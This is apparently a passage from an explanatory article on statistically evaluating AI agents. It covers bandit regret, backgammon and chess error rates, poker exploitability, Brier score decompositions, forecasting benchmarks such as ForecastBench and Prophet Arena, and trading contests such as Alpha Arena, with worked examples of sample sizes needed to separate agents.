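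The wording of a task can also affect an agent's regret. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three arms with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. It scaled regret so that always choosing the best arm scores 0, always choosing the worst scores 1, and choosing at random scores 0.5. When the arms had meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as UCB. When the arms were items of clothing and the worst one sounded like the best choice for the customer, the model's regret rose to 0.56. OLMo-3.1 32B, an open model, scored 1.00 when the worst arm was labelled "Highest", which means it chose that arm every time. It is reasonable for an agent to start with the arm that sounds best, since names are often informative, but not to ignore the other arms for the whole run.

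In business tasks, breaking regret into its sources can show how to improve an agent. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) compares an agent's profit with that of an oracle that knows each customer's preferences. It separates profit lost on sales the agent should have won from profit lost by selling at too low a price. The oracle's profit also depends on competitors' offers, which can differ between runs. The study therefore recalculates the oracle's profit using the median competitor across all models, so that an agent with weak competitors isn't held to a higher standard.

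### Error rates in backgammon and chess

Nobody knows the optimal policy for backgammon or chess, but computer programs play both games well enough to serve as a reference. In backgammon, the equity of a position is the average result a player can expect from it. In an example from *Backgammon Articles*, a collection on the game's theory, a player with an equity of +0.3 rolls well. The best move would raise the equity to +0.5, but the player makes a worse move that raises it to only +0.4. The player's luck on that turn was +0.2 and the error was 0.1.

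The program GNU Backgammon adds up the equity a player gave up over a match. The error rate is this total divided by the number of unforced moves, those with more than one legal option, as the manual's page *Checker play statistics* and a post on the bug-gnubg mailing list (2024) explain. According to freerangestats.info's *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016), players usually call a loss of 0.020 in one turn an error and a loss of 0.080 a blunder. GNU Backgammon rates an average loss of 0.002–0.005 per move as world class.

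A player can lose a match despite making smaller errors than the opponent. In 1998, version 3.1 of TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself, lost a 100-game match to the expert Malcolm Davis by 8 points. The encyclopedia article *TD Gammon* also reports rollouts, in which a computer plays each position to the end many times to estimate its equity. By that measure, TD-Gammon's errors lost it 0.050 points per game and Davis's lost him 0.183. Over 100 games, that difference should have put the program about 13 points ahead.

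Chess has no dice, but a bad move can still go unpunished if the opponent doesn't see the right reply. Chess programs evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If the best move keeps a position at +50 and the player's move lowers it to −30, the move loses 80 centipawns. The average loss per move is a common measure of accuracy, but it counts every centipawn equally. A drop from +50 to −50 reduces the chance of winning far more than a drop from +900 to +800, which hardly changes it. Converting the evaluations to winning chances before averaging accounts for this difference.

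Both measures also depend on the positions a player reaches. An agent that steers toward simple positions will make fewer errors than an equally good agent that plays complicated ones, so a small difference in error rate is weak evidence of a difference in skill unless the agents faced similar decisions. A tester can avoid this by giving every agent the same positions.

### Value mistakes, frequency mistakes and exploitability

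For poker, the usual reference is a solver, a program that approximates a Nash equilibrium and reports the expected value of each action. PokerBench tests language models on 11,000 situations that a solver has already worked out. But the right strategy often chooses at random among several actions, so grading one decision at a time can miss serious mistakes.

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A value mistake is an action that an equilibrium strategy would never take and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that is sometimes right but that the player chooses too often or too rarely.

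Suppose the pot contains 10 big blinds, and on the last round the opponent bets 10 more. The agent's hand can beat only a bluff. At equilibrium, the opponent bets twice as many winning hands as bluffs, so calling earns 1/3 × 20 − 2/3 × 10 = 0. Folding also earns 0 from this point on. A solver will therefore assign the agent zero regret whether it calls or folds.

The agent's frequencies still matter, because an opponent can respond to them. If the agent always holds a hand like this one, it should call half the time. A bluff then wins 10 big blinds half the time and loses 10 half the time, for an average of zero. If the agent always folds, it makes no value mistake, but an opponent who notices can win 10 big blinds every time by betting.

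Exploitability measures this weakness as the difference between what an equilibrium strategy would guarantee and what the player's strategy earns against its most damaging opponent. In rock-paper-scissors with 1 point at stake, a player who chooses rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. Exploitability is 1 for a player who always chooses rock and 0 for one who chooses all three moves equally often.

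To measure exploitability exactly, a tester needs the agent's probabilities in every situation, not just a record of its good and bad moves, and must then find the best strategy against them. This is possible in small games, but full no-limit Hold'em is too large. Testers can instead train an opponent to beat the agent. The opponent's long-run winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, since a better opponent might win more. GTO Wizard's benchmark uses a fixed opponent, so it detects only value mistakes.

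### Imperfect oracles and weak opponents

Poor value estimates only add noise to an AIVAT score, but they can bias decision scoring. If the reference program undervalues a good move, the agent loses points every time it plays that move, and playing more games does not remove the error. *Backgammon Articles* notes that the leading backgammon programs disagreed about equities and even about the correct moves, so they could not all be right.

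This can reverse a ranking. The GNU Backgammon manual, in *Overall rating*, gives the example of a match between a version of the program that looks ahead two turns and a weaker version that doesn't look ahead. If the weaker version analyzes the match, it will rate itself the favorite, because it scores its own moves as correct. The same can happen to any AI agent that plays better than its reference. The manual recommends luck-adjusted match results as an unbiased alternative. If those results are consistently better than an agent's error rate would predict, the mistakes may be the reference's rather than the agent's.

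Even a perfect reference would score moves as if the opponent played perfectly, so it can undervalue moves that exploit a weak opponent. In backgammon, a player might give up 0.05 of equity to reach a position where a weak opponent is likely to go wrong. If the opponent's typical mistake there loses 0.20, the choice improves the player's expected result when the chance of that mistake is more than 25 percentage points higher than after the best move. An error rate counts the 0.05 as a mistake whether or not the choice improves the expected result.

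The post on the bug-gnubg mailing list says that such choices can be right but are very easy to overdo, because the player accepts a certain loss for a mistake the opponent may not make. To find out whether an agent exploits weak opponents well, a tester has to measure its luck-adjusted winnings against them.

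## Scoring probability forecasts

A forecasting agent's decision is the probability it gives to an event, such as an election win or an interest-rate cut. Scoring it by regret would mean comparing that probability with the event's true chance, which nobody knows for a one-off event. The outcome shows only whether the event happened.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

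Counting correct predictions ignores confidence, though it would be simpler. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a 60% chance. A forecaster who says 0.6 and one who says 1 both expect the event to happen, so both are right 60% of the time, but the first has an expected Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.40.

### The unavoidable part of the score

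If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the agent's error, or its regret against an oracle that knows q. The second part is the same for every agent, including that oracle. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this equation to show that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

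Suppose q is 0.7. An agent that forecasts 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, and one that forecasts 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22. About 95% of the second agent's expected score comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the rest comes from its mistake.

The actual score on a question also differs from the expected one. With X for the outcome, the difference is

luck = (X − q)(1 − 2p)

For the forecast of 0.7, the luck is −0.12 if the event happens and +0.28 if it doesn't. A tester who knew q could subtract this luck exactly, as AIVAT subtracts the luck of the cards. Since q is unknown, testers have to average over many questions or compare agents on the same questions.

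### Calibration error, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score without knowing any true chances. The analyst sorts the forecasts into groups with the same or similar probabilities and uses the share of events that happened in each group in place of q. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's forecast and its observed frequency. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, so it is higher when the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency. Murphy called calibration error "reliability", but it is an error and is unrelated to the reliability of a ranking.

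Here is an invented set of ten forecasts in two groups.

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

The overall frequency is 0.4, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The first group's forecast is off by 0.2 and the second's is exactly right, which gives a calibration error of (5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0)/10 = 0.02. Each group's frequency differs from the overall frequency by 0.2, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The Brier score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, the same as the average of the ten squared errors.

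Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In another example from Yang and colleagues, two events have true chances of 0.9 and 0.1. A forecaster who says 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated but can't tell them apart, and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. One who says 1 and 0 is overconfident but has a better expected score of 0.10.

The split can help explain why a score changed. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Claude Opus's score improved from 0.207 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 to 0.193 on questions resolved from the end of June 2025, most of which were too recent for its training data. It separated events less well on the newer questions, with resolution falling from 0.048 to 0.034, but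 its calibration error also fell, from 0.023 to 0.012. The largest change was in uncertainty, which fell from 0.233 to 0.215 because the newer outcomes were more lopsided and therefore easier to forecast.

Uncertainty is a property of the question set, so it is the same for every agent that answers those questions and can't show whether a particular agent was lucky. The other two terms vary between agents, but luck biases both when the groups are small.

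Suppose the agent in the example is perfectly calibrated, with true chances of 0.8 and 0.2. The observed frequency in a group of five questions has a variance of 0.16/5 = 0.032, so the formula gives an average calibration error of 0.032 even though the true value is zero. The 0.02 in the example is therefore not evidence of poor calibration. The formula also overestimates resolution, giving 0.106 on average instead of 0.09.

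The bias remains noticeable with hundreds of forecasts if the analyst uses many groups. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov simulated agents that each made about 350 forecasts, and sorted each agent's forecasts into ten groups. With forecasts spread over all ten, luck alone would give a perfectly calibrated agent a calibration error of about 0.005. All the simulated agents except one that guessed at random had calibration errors between 0.005 and 0.012. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute one agent's small lead over the market to better calibration, but its calibration error was only 0.003 lower than the market's.

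Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that Brier score decompositions generally assume repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. But in an AI benchmark, a group of forecasts near 0.8 might mix football matches with central-bank decisions. If the agent is overconfident about one topic and underconfident about the other, the errors can cancel within the group and make the agent look well calibrated.

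### Bias, information and noise

Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed a different split in 2021, known as the BIN model. Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much forecasts vary with whatever decides the outcome, and noise is how much they vary for irrelevant reasons.

Noise in this sense counts as part of the forecaster's skill, because it makes the expected score worse. If an agent's forecasts for the same question have mean m and variance v, and the true chance is q, its expected score is (m − q)² + v + q(1 − q). When the true chance is 0.7, an agent that gives 0.6 half the time and 0.8 half the time is right on average, but its expected score is 0.22, the same as if it always gave 0.6. Averaging several of its forecasts would remove most of this loss, but would not correct a bias or add information the agent lacks.

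The model estimates the three parts by assuming that a hidden, normally distributed quantity determines each event and that each forecast is an imperfect reading of that quantity. An analyst fits the model to all the forecasts together, without sorting them into groups.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied the BIN model to five versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They trained each version with a different scoring rule as its reward, then collected five forecasts from each on 965 new questions. The version trained on the Brier score scored 0.1648 and the one trained on a logarithmic score 0.1653, compared with 0.1861 for the original model. According to the BIN model, the Brier-trained version had gained more information and the log-trained version had less noise. A user who can average repeated forecasts might therefore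 prefer the Brier-trained version, while the log-trained version may suit someone who acts on single forecasts.

The estimates depend on the assumed distribution. The three parts add up to the difference in Brier scores that the BIN model predicts. In this experiment, the predicted and observed differences were one to two percentage points apart when expressed as percentages of the original model's score. The BIN model can't remove luck from a short record. If an agent forecasts 0.3 on 20 questions and ten of the events happen, the data will suggest a bias toward low probabilities, even if the forecasts were right and the outcomes were unusual.

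### How many questions a comparison needs

Two agents that answer the same question face the same outcome, so a paired comparison removes much of the luck. If they forecast pA and pB, the difference between their scores is

(pA − X)² − (pB − X)² = pA² − pB² − 2X(pA − pB)

Only the last term depends on the outcome, so the variance of the difference is 4(pA − pB)²q(1 − q).

If two agents again forecast 0.7 and 0.6, and the true chance is 0.7, the better agent gains 0.07 on the other when the event happens and loses 0.13 when it doesn't. Its average gain is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question, and the variance of the gain is 4 × 0.01 × 0.21 = 0.0084. By the formula used earlier for training seeds, the agents would need to answer 7.85 × 0.0084/0.01², or about 660, independent questions to give an 80% chance of detecting this gap. If they answered separate sets of questions, each would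 need about 3,300.

The number falls quickly as the forecasts move apart. In this table, one agent forecasts the true chance of 0.7 on every question.

| Other agent's forecast | Expected gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.0025 | 2,640 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 660 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 165 |

In short tests, luck tends to favor overconfident agents. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* warns that in human forecasting contests, justified caution usually loses over a small set of questions. Suppose five unrelated events each have a 10% chance of happening. One agent correctly forecasts 0.10 for each, and another forecasts 0.02. There is a 59% chance that none of the events happens and the overconfident agent wins. If at least one happens, the cautious agent wins, and by a large enough margin that its expected score is better.

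Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many forecasts an agent needs to show that it beats a market price. They assumed even chances, a typical disagreement of 0.15 between agent and market, and a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage.

| True lead over the market in Brier score | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
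| 0.005 | 5,567 |

A two-sided test, which also allows for the agent being worse, would need about 27% more questions. A lead of 0.02 is large. If the market's probability is off by 0.15 on every question and the agent's is exactly right, the agent's lead is only 0.15², or 0.0225.

Under the paper's own variance formula, the standard error grows in proportion to an agent's disagreement with the market, although the paper also suggests that it shrinks when the disagreement is strong. Bold forecasts are easier to evaluate only if they are right, because a correct agent's lead grows with the square of the disagreement, faster than the standard error.

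### Related questions

These calculations assume independent questions, but many forecasting questions depend on the same events. An agent that underestimates a candidate may be wrong about the presidency, several states and the winning margin, all because of one result. Those questions provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have correlation r, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the comparison that needed 660 independent questions needs about 1,980.

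This grouping is strong in Prophet Arena, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built. Its data set had 72,136 yes-or-no questions about only 1,367 events, an average of 53 per event. One event might be a basketball championship, with a separate question for each team. Yang and colleagues average the scores within each event before averaging across events, so that events with many questions don't dominate. For confidence intervals, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend methods that account for the grouping, such as a bootstrap that resamples whole blocks of related questions.

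### Adjusting for difficulty

Agents tested at different times usually answer different questions, which rules out a direct paired comparison. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has this problem because it keeps adding new questions and agents. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that the benchmark therefore replaced plain Brier scores with difficulty-adjusted ones.

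The simplest adjustment subtracts the score of a reference forecast, such as a market price, from the agent's score. Suppose agent A scores 0.08 on questions where the market scored 0.06, while agent B scores 0.11 on questions where the market scored 0.12. A has the better Brier score, but it did 0.02 worse than the market, while B did 0.01 better.

This adjustment also removes some of the luck, because a surprising outcome hurts the market's score too. Since the agent and the market are compared on the same question, the remaining variance is 4(p − b)²q(1 − q), where b is the market price. An agent that copies the price always scores exactly zero.

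Without a reference forecast, an analyst can estimate each question's difficulty from the agents' results. A two-way fixed-effects model treats each score as the sum of an agent effect and a question effect. If agents A and B share some questions, and B and C share others, the model can compare A with C through B. The errors in the A-B and B-C comparisons both add to the error in the A-C comparison.

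*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench, reports that when the institute tested its method in simulations, rankings by difficulty-adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score.

Dominus found that an agent's lead over the market depends on how hard the questions are, which makes the adjustment work less well. When the market's squared error rose by 1 unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.67, so a set with many hard questions would make most agents look better than they are. Part of this may come from hedging, since an agent whose forecasts stay closer to 0.5 has a smaller error when the market is confident and wrong. For the human experts on ForecastBench, though, Dominus estimated that the mix of questions shifted the adjusted score by only 0.0006.

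Scores also depend on when a forecast is made, because an event can be very uncertain a week before the result and nearly settled an hour before. Yang and colleagues found that several leading models beat the market far in advance, but the market overtook them near the end as traders reacted to news. They excluded forecasts made in the last three hours, which mainly test access to fresh information.

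### Prophet Arena and Foresight Arena

Prophet Arena gave the same news summaries and market prices to 23 models, counting different reasoning settings as separate models. The table shows selected results from 2025, with 95% intervals.

| Rank | Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 ± 0.006 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 0.187 ± 0.005 |
| 3 | Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 |
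| 6 | Grok 4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 |
| 16 | GPT-4o | 0.198 ± 0.007 |
| 23 | Qwen3-235B | 0.234 ± 0.007 |
| 24 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 ± 0.018 |

The last two entries in the full table are the only neighbors whose intervals don't overlap. The leader's interval overlaps or touches those of the next 14 entries, and GPT-4o's is the first that is clearly separate from it. These intervals treat each forecaster separately, although all faced the same kinds of events. Paired intervals would probably separate some more neighbors, but Yang and colleagues did not publish them.

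Sports made up 76% of the events, so Yang and colleagues also tried more balanced sets of questions. The five models they checked kept the same order. When sports fell to a quarter of the questions, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.179 to 0.128 and the market's improved from 0.188 to 0.149. Most of that change came from easier questions, which is why Brier scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly.

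Foresight Arena uses questions from Polymarket and makes agents commit to their forecasts before they can see one another's. Its April 2026 paper ranks simulated agents, using names such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as placeholders, so the ranking is not evidence about the real models.

The simulation shows how little a plausible test can distinguish between agents. After about 350 forecasts, the three best simulated agents led the market by 0.003–0.005, each with a standard error of almost 0.004. No informed agent was clearly separated from its neighbors in the ranking, but the agent that guessed at random was, trailing the market by 0.139.

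### Newer and larger models on Polymarket questions

A September 2026 study by Li and colleagues tested two versions each of Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and the open model Qwen2.5. The models received only the question, with no search results or market prices. On questions resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216.

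The study compares pairs of models on the questions that both answered. A positive change means that the second model was worse.

| Comparison | Change in Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | +0.004 | −0.004 to 0.011 |
| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 | +0.009 | 0.001 to 0.017 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.1 | −0.003 | −0.011 to 0.004 |
| Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6 | +0.004 | −0.005 to 0.014 |
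| Qwen 7B to Qwen 32B | −0.024 | −0.035 to −0.014 |

The separate intervals for the two Opus models, 0.173–0.193 and 0.181–0.203, overlap considerably, but the paired interval for their difference excludes zero and suggests that the newer model was worse. This evidence is weak, because the gap is about 2.2 standard errors and would not be significant after a standard correction for the table's five comparisons. The improvement from the small Qwen model to the large one is more than four standard errors and would remain significant.

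In order of score, the six models are Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Qwen 32B and Qwen 7B. No two neighboring Claude models are separated, but the two Qwen models are. Opus 4.6 and Qwen 32B are probably separated too. The study gives no paired interval for them, but their individual intervals and the typical correlation of 0.53 between Claude and Qwen errors imply a gap of more than three standard errors.

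The comparison between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 is less secure for two reasons. Li and colleagues could not read a usable probability from Sonnet 4.6 on about a quarter of the newer questions. Sonnet 4.6's training data also ran to January 2026, so it might have included the outcomes of 480 of the 1,152 questions in the comparison. Despite that possible advantage, Sonnet 4.6 was no better than Sonnet 4.5.

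The intervals come from resampling individual questions, so they are too narrow if there are groups of related questions. That would further weaken the evidence about the Opus models.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench compares AI agents with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and the rest from regularly updated data such as economic statistics and share prices. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the benchmark uses their median forecast.

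The leaderboard reports the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect foresight scores 100, and always forecasting 0.5 scores 50. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that an agent from the company Cassi AI had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions. Dominus's analysis gives the figures for August. The adjusted score is relative to the market, so negative is better.

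| | Adjusted Brier score | 95% interval | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 |

The two intervals overlap almost completely. If we treat the scores as independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from Cassi being 0.029 better to 0.020 worse. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions. Even if Cassi's score were known exactly, the superforecasters would have to answer roughly 1,500 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size. All 57 questions date from the same day, so a few political or economic surprises could have affected many of them.

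The overall results, which include the data questions, are similarly close. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether superforecasters and the leading agents differed in accuracy, and got one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these differences is statistically significant. The results are consistent with equal accuracy, but the test is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful lead for either side.

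Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI agents with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and announced a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a participant says that if enough agents take the test, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

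Dominus tested 527 entries against the market and corrected for the number of tests. No entry was significantly better, and 442 were significantly worse. Cassi and the superforecasters each beat the market in an uncorrected test. Those two results deserve some weight because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before Dominus ran the analysis.

ForecastBench shows agents a price from ten days before the forecast is due, but adjusts their scores using the price on the due date. Over 3,175 questions, the earlier price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the later one 0.0767, so an agent that copied the price it saw would trail the later price by about 0.008. Dominus describes the 442 agents as losing to the price they were shown, but they were measured against the later, more accurate price, and some may have matched or even beaten the one they saw.

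Index values from different dates aren't comparable either. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions to the adjusted score before converting it to the index, and the newer questions were harder.

### A comparison with current human forecasters

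The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by having professional forecasters and AI agents answer the same questions each season. It compares a team of professionals with a team of the best agents. The score is zero if the teams do equally well and negative if the agents do worse. In the second quarter of 2025, the agents scored −20.0, with a 95% interval of −28.6 to −11.4, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

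*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the agents' score had risen to −0.26 by summer 2026. The p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could really be ahead by as much as 6 points. The improvement since 2025 is more than three standard errors, but the one-point gain since spring 2026 could easily be luck.

Metaculus also ranks individuals. In summer 2026, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. The order within such a list is less certain than the comparison between teams. *FutureEval Spring Results* notes that luck is more likely to misplace someone when more individuals are compared, and the summer list had 274 AI agents.

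## Scoring agents by the money they make

An agent that forecasts better than the market price can profit by trading against it, so some developers rank agents by the money they make rather than by their forecasts. Profit is easy to understand and doesn't require anyone to write an answer key, but it is a very noisy score.

A live market happens only once. If prices rise during a contest, an agent that mostly buys will look skilled, however many trades it makes. Its trades also tend to win or lose together. Six positions with pairwise correlations of 0.8 carry about as much information as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent bets, by the same formula as for related forecasting questions.

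Trading with borrowed money, which traders call leverage, makes the swings larger. An agent whose positions are worth ten times its own money loses everything if prices fall by 10%. With bets that large, one or two trades can decide where an agent finishes.

### Beta, alpha and the Sharpe ratio

An agent's return is its profit or loss as a percentage of the money it started with. Some of that return comes simply from owning things whose prices rose. To separate this part, analysts fit the following equation to the agent's daily returns:

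agent's return − safe return = alpha + beta × (market's return − safe return) + noise

The safe return is what short-term government debt pays. Beta is the agent's exposure to the market, or how much its return tends to change when the market's return changes by 1 point. Alpha is the agent's average return after subtracting the safe return and the return explained by its market exposure. If government debt pays 4% in a year when the market returns 12%, an agent with a beta of 0.5 should earn 4 + 0.5 × (12 − 4) = 8%. If it earns 9%, its alpha is 1 point.

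Market exposure can be profitable in the long run, but an index fund provides it cheaply, so alpha is the better measure of what a trading agent adds. Estimates of alpha still contain luck. If the noise has a standard deviation of 7% a year, an estimate from one year of trading has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk. It is the average return above the safe return, divided by the standard deviation of returns. Analysts usually annualise it by multiplying the daily figure by the square root of the number of trading days in a year. Doubling an agent's leverage doubles both the average and the standard deviation, so the ratio stays about the same, apart from borrowing costs.

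If returns are independent and roughly normal, the annualised ratio S has a standard error of approximately

√(1/Y + S²/(2n))

Y is the length of the record in years and n is the number of returns. When S is near zero, only the first term matters. A 17-day contest in a market that never closes lasts 17/365 = 0.047 years, so the standard error is √(1/0.047), or about 4.6. Recording returns every minute instead of every day would not reduce this error, because the first term depends only on Y.

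| Length of record | Standard error of a Sharpe ratio near zero | True ratio needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 4.6 | 13 |
| 1 month | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| 2 months | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The US stock market's long-run Sharpe ratio is about 0.4 to 0.5. An agent with a ratio of 1 would be an excellent investment, but it would need almost eight years to have an 80% chance of showing that its ratio is above zero.

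### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 the AI company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies. The models could use leverage to bet on six coins rising or falling. Every two or three minutes they received prices and technical indicators, but no news. The contest, called Alpha Arena, ended on 3 November after 17 days. The table shows the final balances that Nof1's founder posted, as reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

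| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

The contest's website showed somewhat lower figures, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%.

During the contest, Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* warned that "early successes may be the result of luck". It added that the sample was small and that the ranking had changed from run to run in earlier trials.

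One trade described in that post shows how large the bets were. On 19 October, Claude bought about $67,000 of Bitcoin when its account was worth $10,259. It planned to sell if the price of Bitcoin rose to $111,000, for a profit of about $1,840, or fell to $106,361, for a loss of about $1,030. Bitcoin reached the higher price the next day. If the price had first fallen by 1.5%, Claude would have sold at a loss and been about $2,900 worse off, which is more than the final gap between first and second place.

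The standings changed just as quickly. DeepSeek had $14,764 on 31 October, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, and lost 29% of that in the last three days.

Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, compared the models with a program that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and numbers of trades. Around 27 October, when Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, about 10% of the random traders had done as well as the leader. Since Alpha Arena had six contestants, the more relevant figure is the chance that at least one of six random traders would do that well. That chance is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, if they traded independently. Ross found no sign that any model had done better than random by the end of the contest.

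The ranking may partly reflect the direction of the bets. Nof1 noted that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini bet on falling prices much more often than the other three models, and Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini took the bottom three places. Chance alone would produce that split one time in 20. The split suggests that the models differed in exposure, and betting on falling prices might have been an advantage in a different fortnight.

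### Ninety-one backtests

A backtest replays past prices, so a tester can repeat it and choose both rising and falling markets. The most thorough backtest of this kind, in Jackson Wang's *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), covers the US stock market's rally from January to November 2026, its fall in 2022, and its crash and rebound in 2020.

Each agent started with $100,000 and could hold shares in up to ten of 56 large companies. It could not borrow money or bet on prices falling. After every fifth trading day, it received prices, indicators and news, then placed its orders. The simulator filled the orders at the next morning's opening price and charged realistic trading costs. Some runs showed the real company names and dates, while "blind" runs replaced them with codes.

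The study covered 91 runs of six models from four companies. It split each run's return into alpha and exposures to the overall market, small companies, growth companies, and shares that had recently done well. The table shows the blind runs. SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, and alpha is in percent a year.

| Model | 2026 return | 2026 beta | 2026 alpha | 2022 alpha | 2020 alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
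| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.59 | +1.8 | −0.5 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | 0.35 | +3.5 | −3.0 | −8.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | 0.59 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | 0.70 | −1.6 | −8.9 | −9.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 0.23 | −3.2 | 0.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | 0.19 | −8.7 | +2.7 | +7.7 |
| SPY | 12.1% | | | | |

None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant. Llama 3.2 3B, by far the smallest model, usually bought one share and kept it, and it has both the highest alpha in the table and one of the lowest.

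Some agents may have had skill that these results couldn't reveal, because a typical run's alpha had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. At that level of noise, detecting a true alpha of 3% a year would take about 45 years of trading. The average alpha over all runs is a more precise measure. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the models as a group are unlikely to have had a useful edge.

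Exposure explained most of the returns. When the absolute values of the four exposure parts and alpha are added up, the exposures make up 78% of the total in the median run. In 2022, for example, the agents kept more than half of their money out of shares, and all six models lost less than SPY on average. Anyone who had kept that much out of shares would also have lost less, so the smaller losses don't by themselves show skill.

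Two runs of the same model in the same period, with different seeds, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. The seed only determined the codes for the companies, and reruns with the same seed differed by about as much (5.4 points). So most of the variation probably came from the models' sampling, though some of those reruns also used slightly different code.

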